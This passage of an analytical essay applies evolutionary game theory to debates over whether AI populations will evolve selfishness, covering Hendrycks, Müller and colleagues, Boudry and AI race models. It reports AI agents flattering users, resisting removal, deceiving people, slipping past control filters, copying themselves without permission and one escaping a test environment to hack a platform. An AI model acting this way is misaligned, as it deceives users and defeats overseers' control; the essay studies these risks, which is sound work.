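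The match is exact for a rare defector among cooperators. Substituting k = 2s − 1 into the condition for a zero lead gives s = (2a − b − c)/(2(a − c)), the limit already derived for Roca and colleagues' model. The limits of s = 2 in the Harmony example and s = 5 in their second Harmony game correspond to k = 3 and k = 9. So, at least for a rare defector, speed affects the outcome in their model only by changing how much agents compete with their own partners.

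Competing with partners hurts cooperators in other games too. In the Snowdrift game, Hauert and Miękisz find that a population that would otherwise settle at 70% cooperators settles at 50% if the rival is always one of an agent's four partners. Cooperators disappear if the population would otherwise settle below 40%. Simulations with 10,000 agents agreed with these predictions. In a Stag Hunt where a hare is worth half a stag, cooperators normally need to start with more than half the population. They need two thirds if the rival is one of four partners, and they cannot win from any mixed start if it is one of two.

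The most direct evidence that the choice of rivals matters comes from agents arranged on a network, where each plays only its neighbours. Suppose they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its partner. Under one updating rule (birth–death), an agent from anywhere in the population reproduces, with higher earners more likely to do so, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. Under another (death–birth), a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap.

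Hauert and Miękisz note that, when selection is weak, the network does not help cooperators under birth–death updating. Under death–birth updating, cooperators can thrive if the benefit is greater than the cost multiplied by the number of neighbours. The game, the network and the pace are the same in both cases, but the competitors differ. Under death–birth updating, the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it. They tend not to be neighbours of each other, so a cooperator among them has usually not been helping its competitors. Under birth–death updating, a cooperator's competitors include the agents it has just helped. Hauert and Miękisz write of an agent's partners and its competitors that "the more disjoint the two sets are, the better for cooperators".

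### Selection on relative payoff

When k is 1 and the rivals have met, the formula for the cooperator's lead reduces to b − c, its relative payoff. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) builds a dynamic on relative payoff to explain *spite*, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined as a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. The standard replicator equation cannot explain spite, because a strategy that lowers its own payoff becomes less common. Morgan and Steiglitz let selection depend on local outcomes instead of the state of the whole population.

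Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, writes out Morgan and Steiglitz's equation, which replaces each payoff with the relative payoff. With two strategies, the share x of cooperators then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(b − c). Morgan and Steiglitz also allow for intermediate cases by multiplying the partner's payoff by a "degree of spite" β before subtracting it. At β = 0 this is the ordinary replicator equation, and at β = 1 only relative payoff counts.

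A little algebra shows that Hauert and Miękisz's model with k encounters, one of them with the rival, has the same direction of change as Morgan and Steiglitz's model with a degree of spite β = 1/k. In the Harmony example, cooperators win if selection gives the partner's loss less than about a third of the weight it gives the agent's own gain. The "spite" requires no ill will from the agents, whose moves are fixed. It comes from a selection process that rewards a partner's loss.

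Hilbe (2011), in *Local Replicator Dynamics*, derived the same equation from different assumptions: the population is infinite, but agents play and reproduce within small random groups. Karev's version of Hilbe's equation implies that a group of g members corresponds to a degree of spite of 1/(g − 1). Defectors therefore win the Harmony example in groups of four or fewer, and cooperators win in groups of five or more.

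Slow selection offers no protection when the group is the whole population. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, study populations in which everyone plays everyone else before each selection event. They call a strategy *insuperable* if no opponent can earn more than the player who uses it, and prove that every symmetric two-player game has at least one. In the Harmony example, the insuperable strategy is defection, because a defector ties with another defector and beats a cooperator, even though it would have earned more by cooperating.

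Chalub and Souza prove that a move of this kind is more likely than a neutral one to take over in a sufficiently small population, and less likely in a sufficiently large one. In the notation used here, the change comes between (a − d)/(a − c) and (a − d)/(b − d) agents. For the Harmony example, those values are 3.96 and 4.13. Defection is favoured with three agents and cooperation with five. With four, a direct calculation gives defectors a tiny edge. The boundary is at ten agents in the second Harmony game, and at thirteen in Chalub and Souza's own example of an aggressive move in a contest over a resource, where the harm from fighting is well above the resource's value.

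They also give an example with more than two players. Each player may put one unit of money into a pool, which is then multiplied and divided equally among all of them. With four players and a multiplier of 6, each unit contributed returns 1.5 units to every player, including the contributor. If all four contribute, each makes a profit of 5. If one holds back, that player makes 4.5 and the other three make 3.5. Holding back costs the player half a unit but costs each rival one and a half, so a process that copies the highest earner will spread it, even though contributing is the better choice whatever the others do.

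The idea that small populations favour such moves goes back to the economist Mark Schaffer in the late 1980s. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) restate his definition for two players, under which an action is stable in a finite population if it never earns less than the action it faces. These actions are exactly the symmetric equilibria of the game when payoffs are replaced with relative payoffs. In the Harmony example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium after this replacement. Cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium under the payoffs that players receive, but it may not be under the quantity on which selection acts.

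Duersch and colleagues mainly study a simple rule, "imitate the best", under which a player copies the opponent's last move if the opponent earned more. In an earlier experiment, people easily beat every computer opponent in a market game except the one that used this rule. Duersch and colleagues prove that in any symmetric game with two moves, even an opponent who knows exactly what the imitator will do can get ahead by no more than the largest payoff gap possible in a single round.

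An imitator can, however, keep level with its opponent and still do badly. Suppose it starts the Harmony game by cooperating and its opponent defects in every round. The imitator loses the first round by 0.25 to 0.75 and defects from then on. After 100 rounds it has earned 1.24 and its opponent 1.74, so the gap is still only 0.5. If both had cooperated throughout, each would have earned 100.

This kind of competition can benefit people outside the game. Duersch and colleagues cite a result by Fernando Vega-Redondo about firms that choose how much to produce and imitate whichever firm is most profitable. If the firms occasionally make mistakes, their output rises in the long run to the level expected under perfect competition. A firm that expands lowers the price for everyone, but its smaller rivals lose more than it does. The firms earn less than they could have, and their customers pay less.

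### Games in which fast selection raises payoffs

Selection on relative payoff works against a cooperator that helps its partner, but it can also favour an agent that refuses to be exploited. In the Ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer of 4 units out of 20 loses 4, while the proposer loses 16. Chalub and Souza simulated 42,000 agents, each with an amount it would offer and a minimum it would accept. At each step two random agents played one game for 20 units, and the one that earned more replaced the other. Agents that made high offers disappeared first, then those that accepted low ones. The survivors all offered half or less and insisted on half or more.

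That outcome is fair in the sense that no survivor can exploit another. But two survivors reach a deal only if one offers exactly half and the other accepts exactly half, so many of their encounters earn nothing for either side. These failures don't hurt an agent's chances when it is compared only with its partner, because the partner earned nothing either.

The simulations by Roca and colleagues did better, because agents there competed with the whole population and needed successful deals in order to spread. Fast selection also helped fairness. A new agent with a slightly higher minimum inherited the wealth of its parent, the richest agent, so it was unlikely to be the poorest after the next game and be replaced before it could produce copies of its own. Roca and colleagues say that once a few such agents exist, they spread even when selection is very slow. Both sets of simulations select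 extremely fast, but they differ in which agents they compare, and only those by Roca and colleagues reliably produce deals.

The contrast is even clearer in the Stag Hunt. In a model by Kandori and colleagues, every player meets every other player before selection acts, and the population settles in the long run on the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, which is safer for a player who does not know what the partner will do. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, each player has only one partner, and the population settles on the efficient equilibrium, where everyone hunts stag.

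Meeting only one partner can show players how well mutual cooperation pays, because a lucky pairing of cooperators isn't averaged with their failures. Suppose two hunters who cooperate to catch a stag earn 1 each, a hunter who catches a hare earns 0.6, and one who waits for a stag alone earns nothing. In a population of 100, two players try cooperating and the rest hunt hare. If everyone plays everyone else, each cooperator averages 1/99, far below 0.6. If everyone plays only once and the two cooperators happen to meet, they earn 1 each, more than anyone else. Players who copy the most successful strategy they can see will then switch to cooperation.

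In Roca and colleagues' model, the same small number of encounters makes defectors win the Stag Hunt. Two cooperators who meet at s = 1 also earn 1 each, but they are compared only with each other, so their success has no effect on the defectors. Robson and Vega-Redondo's model compares successful cooperators with the whole population, so fast selection favours cooperation there.

This explanation fits Miękisz's qualification that the outcome depends on population size and how often new strategies appear. The chance that two rare cooperators meet is about 1 in 99 in a population of 100, but about 1 in a million in a population of a million. Hauert and Miękisz explain a similar problem in their own Stag Hunt, in which each agent has four partners and almost always copies the better earner. With 100 agents, each comparing its earnings with those of an agent drawn from the whole population,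 cooperation prevailed if a hare was worth less than half a stag. When agents compared earnings only with their partners, cooperation prevailed only if a hare was worth less than a quarter of a stag. Between a quarter and a half, the population spent about equal time in the cooperative and hare-hunting states. The coincidences that help rare cooperators have probabilities of the order of 1/N², where N is the population size, so they matter only if random copying errors are rarer still. The review by Roca and colleagues adds that the efficient outcome requires the game to be the main source of reproductive success. If the game contributes little, the result is the same as when everyone plays everyone.

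### When speed does reverse a Harmony game

How much of the competition has to be between partners for defectors to win? Suppose each choice rests on a single encounter per agent. In a fraction q of comparisons the rival is the agent's own partner, and in the rest it is a stranger. With copying proportional to the payoff gap, defectors gain if

q(c − b) > (1 − q)(f_C − f_D).

As at s = 1, this requires c to exceed b. The fraction q needed then depends on how much payoff an agent loses by defecting. In the Harmony example it is about one third. If c is raised from 0.75 to 0.99, so that an agent loses almost nothing by defecting against a cooperator, a rare defector spreads once q exceeds about 1 in 75. Defectors don't take over at that level, because cooperators still do well when they are rare. For defectors to take over from any starting mix, q must be above roughly one quarter.

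Faster selection can push q over the threshold only if it limits competition to agents that have just played. It does this in Roca and colleagues' basic model, but not when a large baseline fitness brings idle agents back into the competition. Weak selection alone would not undo the reversal, because if every comparison is between partners, defectors still win when ω is small, only more slowly.

Each choice must also be based on a short record. If agents keep their earlier payoffs, every encounter with a third party raises k and makes the encounter with the rival count for less. In the Harmony example, three such encounters per agent are enough to put cooperators ahead, even when the rival is always a former partner. A population of four agents is an exception because each agent's rivals are also its partners, however long the record is.

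In the marketplace, a trader might lose a bargain, see that the other side's agent took three quarters of what the two earned, and switch to that version at once. If most traders do this, q is close to 1 and the misleading version spreads. If they instead check a list of all agents' latest profits before switching, q is close to 0 and the honest version spreads, even when each figure on the list comes from a single bargain.

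## Whether humans steer the evolution of AI

In both versions of that marketplace, people choose which agents to copy and can choose differently if they dislike the result. Writers on the evolution of AI disagree about whether people will keep this power. Some expect people to lose it through competition. Others compare AI systems to farm animals, whose breeders choose which ones reproduce. This dispute is about who selects and for what, whereas the theory of fast selection is about how much agents interact before each choice and who competes with whom.

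### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and that this will make them selfish. He bases the first claim on the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out.

1. Individuals vary. Hendrycks expects many different AI agents, because companies, armies and private users have different needs and will adapt general models to them.
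2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers customise existing agents, and agents can imitate or design other agents. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before.
3. Some kinds of individual spread faster than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more and more websites failed to work properly in it, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

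These conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute Hendrycks's conclusion but accept that AI development can meet the conditions. Hendrycks sees the strength of selection as the open question. Selection would be strong if AI systems change quickly, many kinds of them exist, or companies or countries compete fiercely.

The second part concerns the traits that spread. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends any harm. An agent can win adopters by being useful or by only seeming useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. It can also last longer by being hard to remove, since a firm is less likely to shut down an agent its daily operations depend on. Rules can put an agent at a disadvantage, which Hendrycks illustrates by comparing an agent ordered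 not to break the law with one ordered not to get caught. The second has all the first one's options and can also break the law when that would help it.

Hendrycks thinks competition will discourage people from weeding out such traits. A company that checks all its agents' decisions is slower than a rival that does not, so over the years both check less. In a war, leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they were certain to be defeated without them. Hendrycks also sees a long decline in oversight. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they understand modern deep learning systems much less well.

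Hendrycks concludes that most of the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would not protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity requires a partner who can return a favour, and very capable AI systems might need nothing from humans. Kin selection, in which organisms help their relatives, would lead AI systems to favour each other. Agents that never defect against one another in the Harmony game could therefore still be selfish towards people, as the colluding petrol stations were towards motorists.

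Speed also means something different here than in the theory of fast selection. Hendrycks measures evolution in generations instead of years and expects AI systems to pass through them very quickly, perhaps with thousands of changes an hour. They could then acquire new behaviour after people have tested them. This concern is about G, the number of selection rounds per evaluation, not s.

The step from selection to selfishness is the weak point of the argument. To show that evolution does not need genes, Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is an individual's value of the trait and w is the number of copies it leaves, scaled so that the average is 1, then

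change in average z = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term, the covariance of w and z, is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the average change between an individual and its copies, weighted by the number of copies.

Suppose half the marketplace's agents mislead their partner in 50% of bargains and the other half in 10%, for an average of 30%. In one week, traders' choices increase the number of more misleading agents by 10% and reduce the number of the others by 10%. The first term is then 0.02, and the average rises to 32%. If the marketplace also retrains all its agents that week, lowering each agent's rate by 5 percentage points, the second term is −0.05 and the average falls to 27% instead.

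Lewontin's conditions guarantee that selection changes some trait, but they do not determine whether a particular trait, such as misleading, will increase or decrease, and they put no limit on the second term. In the model by Roca and colleagues, a mixed population playing the Harmony game meets all three conditions at both s = 1 and s = 1,000, yet defectors tend to win at s = 1 and cooperators at s = 1,000. Hendrycks gives separate reasons to expect selfish traits to win, but those depend on what buyers reward and what authorities punish, and both can vary.

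### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) focus on who or what does the selecting. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their *breeder* scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in their *ecosystem* scenarios, selection arises from an open environment without human control.

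Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* discusses examples given by Müller and colleagues. Engineers already breed system prompts and whole models by producing variants and keeping those that score best on a benchmark. The underlying technique, the genetic algorithm, dates from the 1960s. Müller and colleagues' example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites, without anyone selecting for them. Researchers kept the programs inside a closed system.

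The *Darwin Gödel Machine* is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version and tests that version on coding tasks. Müller and colleagues think such methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, partly because the agents also get better at rewriting themselves. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, so people still decide which agents are used to make new ones.

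| Setting | Source of variation | What decides which variants spread | What makes the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | mutation and mating | breeders' preferences | dogs, in matings that breeders arrange |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | a language model that rewrites agents | scores on tasks that researchers chose | a program that researchers run |
| Marketplace of bargaining agents | the marketplace's developers | traders' choices, based on earnings | the marketplace, at traders' request |
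| Tierra | copying errors | competition for memory and processing time | the programs themselves |

A single setting can have features of both breeding and an ecosystem, as the marketplace does. Traders act as breeders because they control the copying and choose profit as their criterion. But which behaviour is profitable depends on the other agents in the marketplace, much as it does in Tierra. Traders therefore get whatever behaviour happens to earn profit, which gives them less control over the result than someone who breeds dogs for gentleness and gets roughly that trait.

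Müller and colleagues are especially concerned about speed. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they expect evolvable AI to pass on traits acquired during its lifetime and to improve itself by design, without waiting for a helpful mutation to occur by chance. Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming". The news site Stuff describes how a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Bacteria similarly gain functions by taking up genes from other bacteria, but without foresight.

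AI populations can also change by routes other than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing variants from Lamarckian inheritance of learned improvements and from search that the agents direct themselves. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects AI evolution to differ radically from biological evolution because earlier AI systems would design their successors, whereas DNA mutates at random. Learned improvements and deliberate redesign belong to the second term of the Price equation, and they can change a population even if every variant leaves the same number of copies. The theory of fast selection covers only the first term, which measures selection, so it cannot predict how quickly or in which direction these other routes will change a population.

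Attempts to control AI agents can also select for agents that escape control. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria behind. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a filter removes 99% of the agents with a certain fault but only half of a rare type whose fault it tends to miss. If that type makes up one in a thousand of the faulty agents at the start, it makes up about 5% of those that remain after one pass and 71% after two. Only about 35 of every 100,000 faulty agents remain by then, but if people or programs copy them, the filter will work much less well the next time.

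The safeguards that Müller and colleagues recommend follow from this view. They say humans must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. They also propose a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, a measure Boudry supports. They want regulators to treat adapters (small add-ons that alter a model's behaviour), fine-tuned versions and merged models as genetic material.

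Rana and Singh describe how an auditor could distinguish breeders from ecosystems by looking for five properties: agents that can create new instances of themselves; prompts, memories or code that persist from one version to the next; ways of producing variation; pressures that select among the results; and access to outside resources such as browsers or cloud computers. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and model merges, and meet fixed limits before release, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud resources by themselves. The marketplace already has persistence, variation and selection, but its agents cannot copy themselves. It would come much closer to an ecosystem if the operator let successful agents rewrite their own instructions and rent computers for further copies.

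### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich start from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. His *Darwinian spaces* arrange evolving populations along several dimensions, including how closely copies resemble the original, whether small changes in design lead to small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. In a textbook case of natural selection, many small random variations arise, offspring inherit them from one or two parents, and no one plans the outcome.

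AI development differs from textbook evolution in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which allows large jumps. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with some foresight guide the process. These people can direct both how variants are produced and which ones are selected, and selection matters more. Even if variants arose at random, deliberate selection could favour traits quite unlike those that survive in the wild.

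Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which inherited differences affect reproduction, including deliberate breeding. Only blind selection, which no one directs, tends to produce selfish creatures. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat AI systems similarly, removing those that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

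Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since people decided which ones to develop, approve and release. A system would "go feral" if it began to copy itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such systems could be a grave danger if they also varied and competed for computing power or money.

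Boudry and Friederich also consider the possibility that AI systems escape human control but plan their own development. Selection would then still have a direction, but humans would no longer choose it. This could happen in the case Harris models, where AI systems design their successors. So even if Boudry and Friederich are right that intelligence will displace blind selection, humans may not be the ones steering.

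Market competition seems to be a problem for Boudry and Friederich's view, because companies can together produce a result that none of them wants. In response, they point to two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines advertise their safety records and can lose customers after a disaster. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, although critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich argue that customers, regulators and courts made safety an advantage in both industries.

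Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, but AI has so many uses that regulators may not be able to list its dangers in advance. Its inner workings are also obscure. The same was true of crops and animals for most of the history of farming, when a breeding experiment could revive a dormant gene and produce a poisonous potato. Boudry and Friederich answer that neither difficulty creates selection pressure for selfishness. That may be right, but AI could still be dangerous without being selfish, as the poisonous potato was.

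Domestication through the market works best for harms that buyers suffer and recognise, as in the airline example. A crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so travellers know about the danger and have a reason to choose safer airlines. In Anthropic's Project Deal, however, people whose agents got worse prices did not notice. Victims outside the transaction, such as a client who hires an unfit contractor because of an agent's false claims, may have no say in which agent is adopted next.

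### The exchange of 2026

In July 2026 Boudry condensed *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* into a comment for the journal PNAS, which had published *Evolvable AI* in April. Müller and colleagues replied there, and Boudry answered them in *What Does AI Want?*. The two sides disagree about how near the danger is and how much protection human breeding of AI offers in the meantime.

One disagreement is about whether many separate users can count as breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at evading filters. Boudry answers that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme. Dogs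 evolved in many directions because their owners wanted different things, and Boudry thinks variety among users likewise makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

That reasoning depends on users wanting different things, which having many users does not guarantee. Dog owners wanted hunters, herders and companions, but the traders in the marketplace all want profit. If misleading agents earn more, nearly all of the thousands of traders will select for them, even without coordinating.

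Boudry accepts that people can select AI systems for harmful purposes, and compares such systems to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He attributes the resulting harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution. Boudry and Friederich similarly argue that an army that breeds AI systems to be lethal has domesticated them, because it controls their reproduction, and that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". This defence protects their claim about selfishness but makes it less relevant to safety, because a regulator who wants to know whether harmful variants will spread learns little from the fact that humans selected them.

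A second disagreement is over whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Müller and colleagues say that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which did not make them harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, so they may be closing the gap that makes control possible. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control, but a chess program can only choose moves in a game, so its record is weak evidence about agents that can write code and operate other computers. Boudry's broader point, that ability alone gives a system no motive for self-preservation, is more persuasive. In Boudry's view, that motive would have to come from the system's programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

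The two sides also disagree about testing. Müller and colleagues write that evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers observe behaviour without understanding what produces it. Such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a variant that fails dangerously once in 10,000 bargains has about a 90% chance of completing a test of 1,000 bargains without failing. If it then handles all 336,000 of the marketplace's weekly bargains, it will fail about 34 times a week. Boudry agrees that testers may see only outward behaviour and that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing genetics. However, few breeders worked with animals that could cause a catastrophe by failing once.

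Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text because they continue stories in the way their human-written training data suggests. On this account, deception does not serve a model's own interests, because the model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. When developers notice deceptive behaviour, they retrain the model and so select against that behaviour. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whatever its origin, can give an AI system leverage over people, which the system might use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

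Boudry's claim about future spread is too general. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents that won contracts gained from false claims about their abilities, and in the marketplace traders adopt whichever version has earned more. In such settings, how well a variant misleads others can affect how many copies people make of it. Retraining counteracts this only if it happens often enough. In the numerical example above, weekly retraining more than offset the effect of the traders' choices. If the marketplace retrained its agents only every six weeks, the more misleading version would grow from 50% to 77% of the population between retrainings. The average rate of misleading bargains would rise by about 11 percentage points before retraining lowered it by 5.

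Boudry and Friederich also object to arguments from deception. An agent that hides its selfishness to pass a test must already be selfish, they argue, so selection for passing tests cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the claim that agents will plan to deceive their breeders, but it does not apply to the filter described earlier, where some agents merely happened to have a fault that was harder to detect. Those agents had no plans or goals, and the hidden fault still became the most common fault among the survivors.

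Müller and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that the danger is near. In these, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues do not attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it could allow an ecosystem to form. A reader of *What Does AI Want?* raised a more recent case, in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These events make it harder to be sure that AI will stay where its developers put it, but they do not yet amount to feral evolution, which would also require copies that persist, vary and compete over many generations.

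Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and would then be very hard to eliminate. Boudry sees the likely result as a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. AI systems that were still domesticated would help to hunt down the feral ones. The comparison is reasonable for slow or simple replicators. Boudry concedes that it would fail if one system improved itself too fast for defenders to respond, but considers this very unlikely.

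The most general disagreement is over how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want governments to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, and several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid itself caused far more clots. Boudry still takes seriously a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms. The two sides are closer on policy than on theory, since both would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

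### Harm without selfishness

In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, Ramsey and Tao (2026) hold that evolving AI is dangerous for reasons other than selfishness, which much of this debate treats as the main danger. If they are right, Boudry and Friederich could completely win their argument with Hendrycks without showing that the evolution of AI is safe.

Cases from other sources support this conclusion. The military breeders that Boudry and Friederich describe get lethal systems because they set out to breed them. In the laboratory populations that Pilgrim and colleagues studied, agents became less accurate because the market penalised long answers but not wrong ones. The potato breeders were trying to improve the crop and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. Humans controlled all these processes, and none of them required an agent that valued its own survival.

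A breeder can make a harmful trait more common without measuring it. Suppose half of all agents are misleading, but 60% of the more profitable half are. A trader who copies only the more profitable half raises the share of misleading agents from 50% to 60% in one round. The same can happen to a company that trains its model on users' ratings, if users tend to prefer flattering answers to correct ones. To prevent this, a breeder would have to measure the harmful trait too and give it enough weight when selecting.

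According to the theory of fast selection, breeding can also go wrong in a more specific way. Suppose the marketplace's operator repeatedly picks a bargain at random, copies the agent that earned more in it and gives the copy to a random trader. The operator sets the criterion and controls every act of copying, so the agents are fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. Yet this is selection between partners, which favours the misleading version in the Harmony example. If the agents instead escaped and copied themselves, each in proportion to its profits from many bargains with many different partners, no human would be in charge of the ecosystem, but the honest version would spread in the same game. The winner depends on the payoffs and on which agents compete with each other, not on whether a human or a program does the copying.

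Human control does give the operator a chance to notice the mistake. In the Harmony example, agents earn an average of 1 per bargain when all are honest, about 0.5 when half are misleading, and 0.01 when all are misleading. An operator who looks at total profits will see this decline and can change the rule. Individual traders may not see it, because each knows only that the other side's agent did better in their last bargain. This is a practical argument for the centralised control that Müller and colleagues recommend, and a weakness in Boudry's comparison with scattered dog breeders. But total profits reflect only the harm that agents do to each other. If the agents instead learned to keep prices high at their customers' expense, profits would rise, and an operator who watched only profits would mistake this for success.

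## Whether safe conduct is the only equilibrium in AI competition

The payoffs in the marketplace example make honesty the better choice against any partner. Real competition may not give safe conduct that advantage. If safe conduct lowers an agent's payoff, unsafe conduct is an equilibrium, and fast selection isn't needed to explain why it spreads. Models of AI development races calculate in detail when safe conduct gives the higher payoff, but their players are companies rather than AI variants, and companies imitate each other's ways of working.

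### The race model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out the model that the 2026 experiments started from. Two companies develop AI over many rounds, share the revenue of each round, and compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. A safe company pays for precautions in every round, while an unsafe one skips them and works faster by a factor v, so it takes more of the revenue and wins the prize. But with probability r, a setback wipes out everything the unsafe company earns in the race. It may also be caught in any round, in which case it earns nothing that round and a safe rival takes all the revenue.

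In a short race the prize is worth far more than the revenue. The average payoffs per round are then roughly as follows, in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds. (An unsafe company's payoff contains v because it earns the prize in fewer rounds.)

| Own conduct | Rival's conduct | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1/2 |
| safe | unsafe | about 0 |
| unsafe | safe | (1 − r)v |
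| unsafe | unsafe | (1 − r)v/2 |

Suppose v is 1.5. Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if r is above 1 − 1/v, or 0.33. Safe conduct is the best reply to a safe rival only if r is above 1 − 1/(2v), or 0.67. Above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78, it is also risk-dominant, and imitation tends to make companies safe. Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone and the range from 0.33 to 0.78 the dilemma zone. In the dilemma zone, companies would earn more if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. With five companies, the compliance zone starts at 0.94, because one unsafe company is enough to take the prize from all the others.

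Even in the compliance zone, safe conduct is rarely the only equilibrium. A safe company with an unsafe rival gets almost nothing, so its best reply is to be unsafe too unless a setback is nearly certain. In one of the paper's examples, with a race of 100 rounds and a prize worth 2,500 times a round's revenue, the probability of a setback, r, has to exceed about 0.98 for safety to be the best reply. Most of the compliance zone is therefore a Stag Hunt, in which both companies being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria. The 0.98 figure and those in the next table are new calculations from the model's payoff formulas.

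If the finish is very far away, the prize hardly matters and a safe company can sustain itself on its share of the revenue. The next table assumes revenue of 4 per round, precautions that cost 1, and the same v of 1.5.

| Chance of being caught in a round | Safe conduct is the only equilibrium if r is above | An unsafe company out-earns its safe rival if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
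| 10% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.17 | never |

If the chance of being caught is above 58%, safe conduct is the only equilibrium even without any setbacks. Detection is thus much more effective than the risk of a setback at turning a long race into a Harmony game.

For fast selection to favour unsafe conduct where safe conduct is the only equilibrium, an unsafe company must also earn more than the safe rival it meets. Both conditions hold only in a narrow band, from 0.70 to 0.75 without detection, and the band disappears once the chance of being caught exceeds one in six. Within the band, one extra race is usually enough to undo the effect. By Hauert and Miękisz's formula, selection works against a rare unsafe company if it has raced twice, once against the company it competes with and once against another.

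The pace of selection can matter more in short races, where the game is a Stag Hunt. In the 100-round example with r at 0.9, two safe companies average 51 per round each, while an unsafe company averages about 15 against a safe rival, which gets 1.8. Safe conduct spreads from any starting share above about 14% if companies learn from the average results of many races. But if each company compares its average earnings only with those of the rival it has just raced, unsafe conduct spreads whatever the mix of safe and unsafe companies.

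In the model so far, a setback harms only the company that caused it. In an extension, it can also destroy the earnings of a safe rival, so precautions no longer protect the company that takes them. If the rival loses everything too and nobody is ever caught, safe conduct cannot be the only equilibrium of a long race at any r below 1. A company with an unsafe rival then faces the same risk of ruin whether or not it is safe itself, and while it survives it earns 2 per round by being unsafe and 0.6 by being safe. The payoffs leave out harm to people outside the race, so Han and colleagues' conclusion that some long races need more risk-taking is based only on what the companies earn.

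### The race as an experiment

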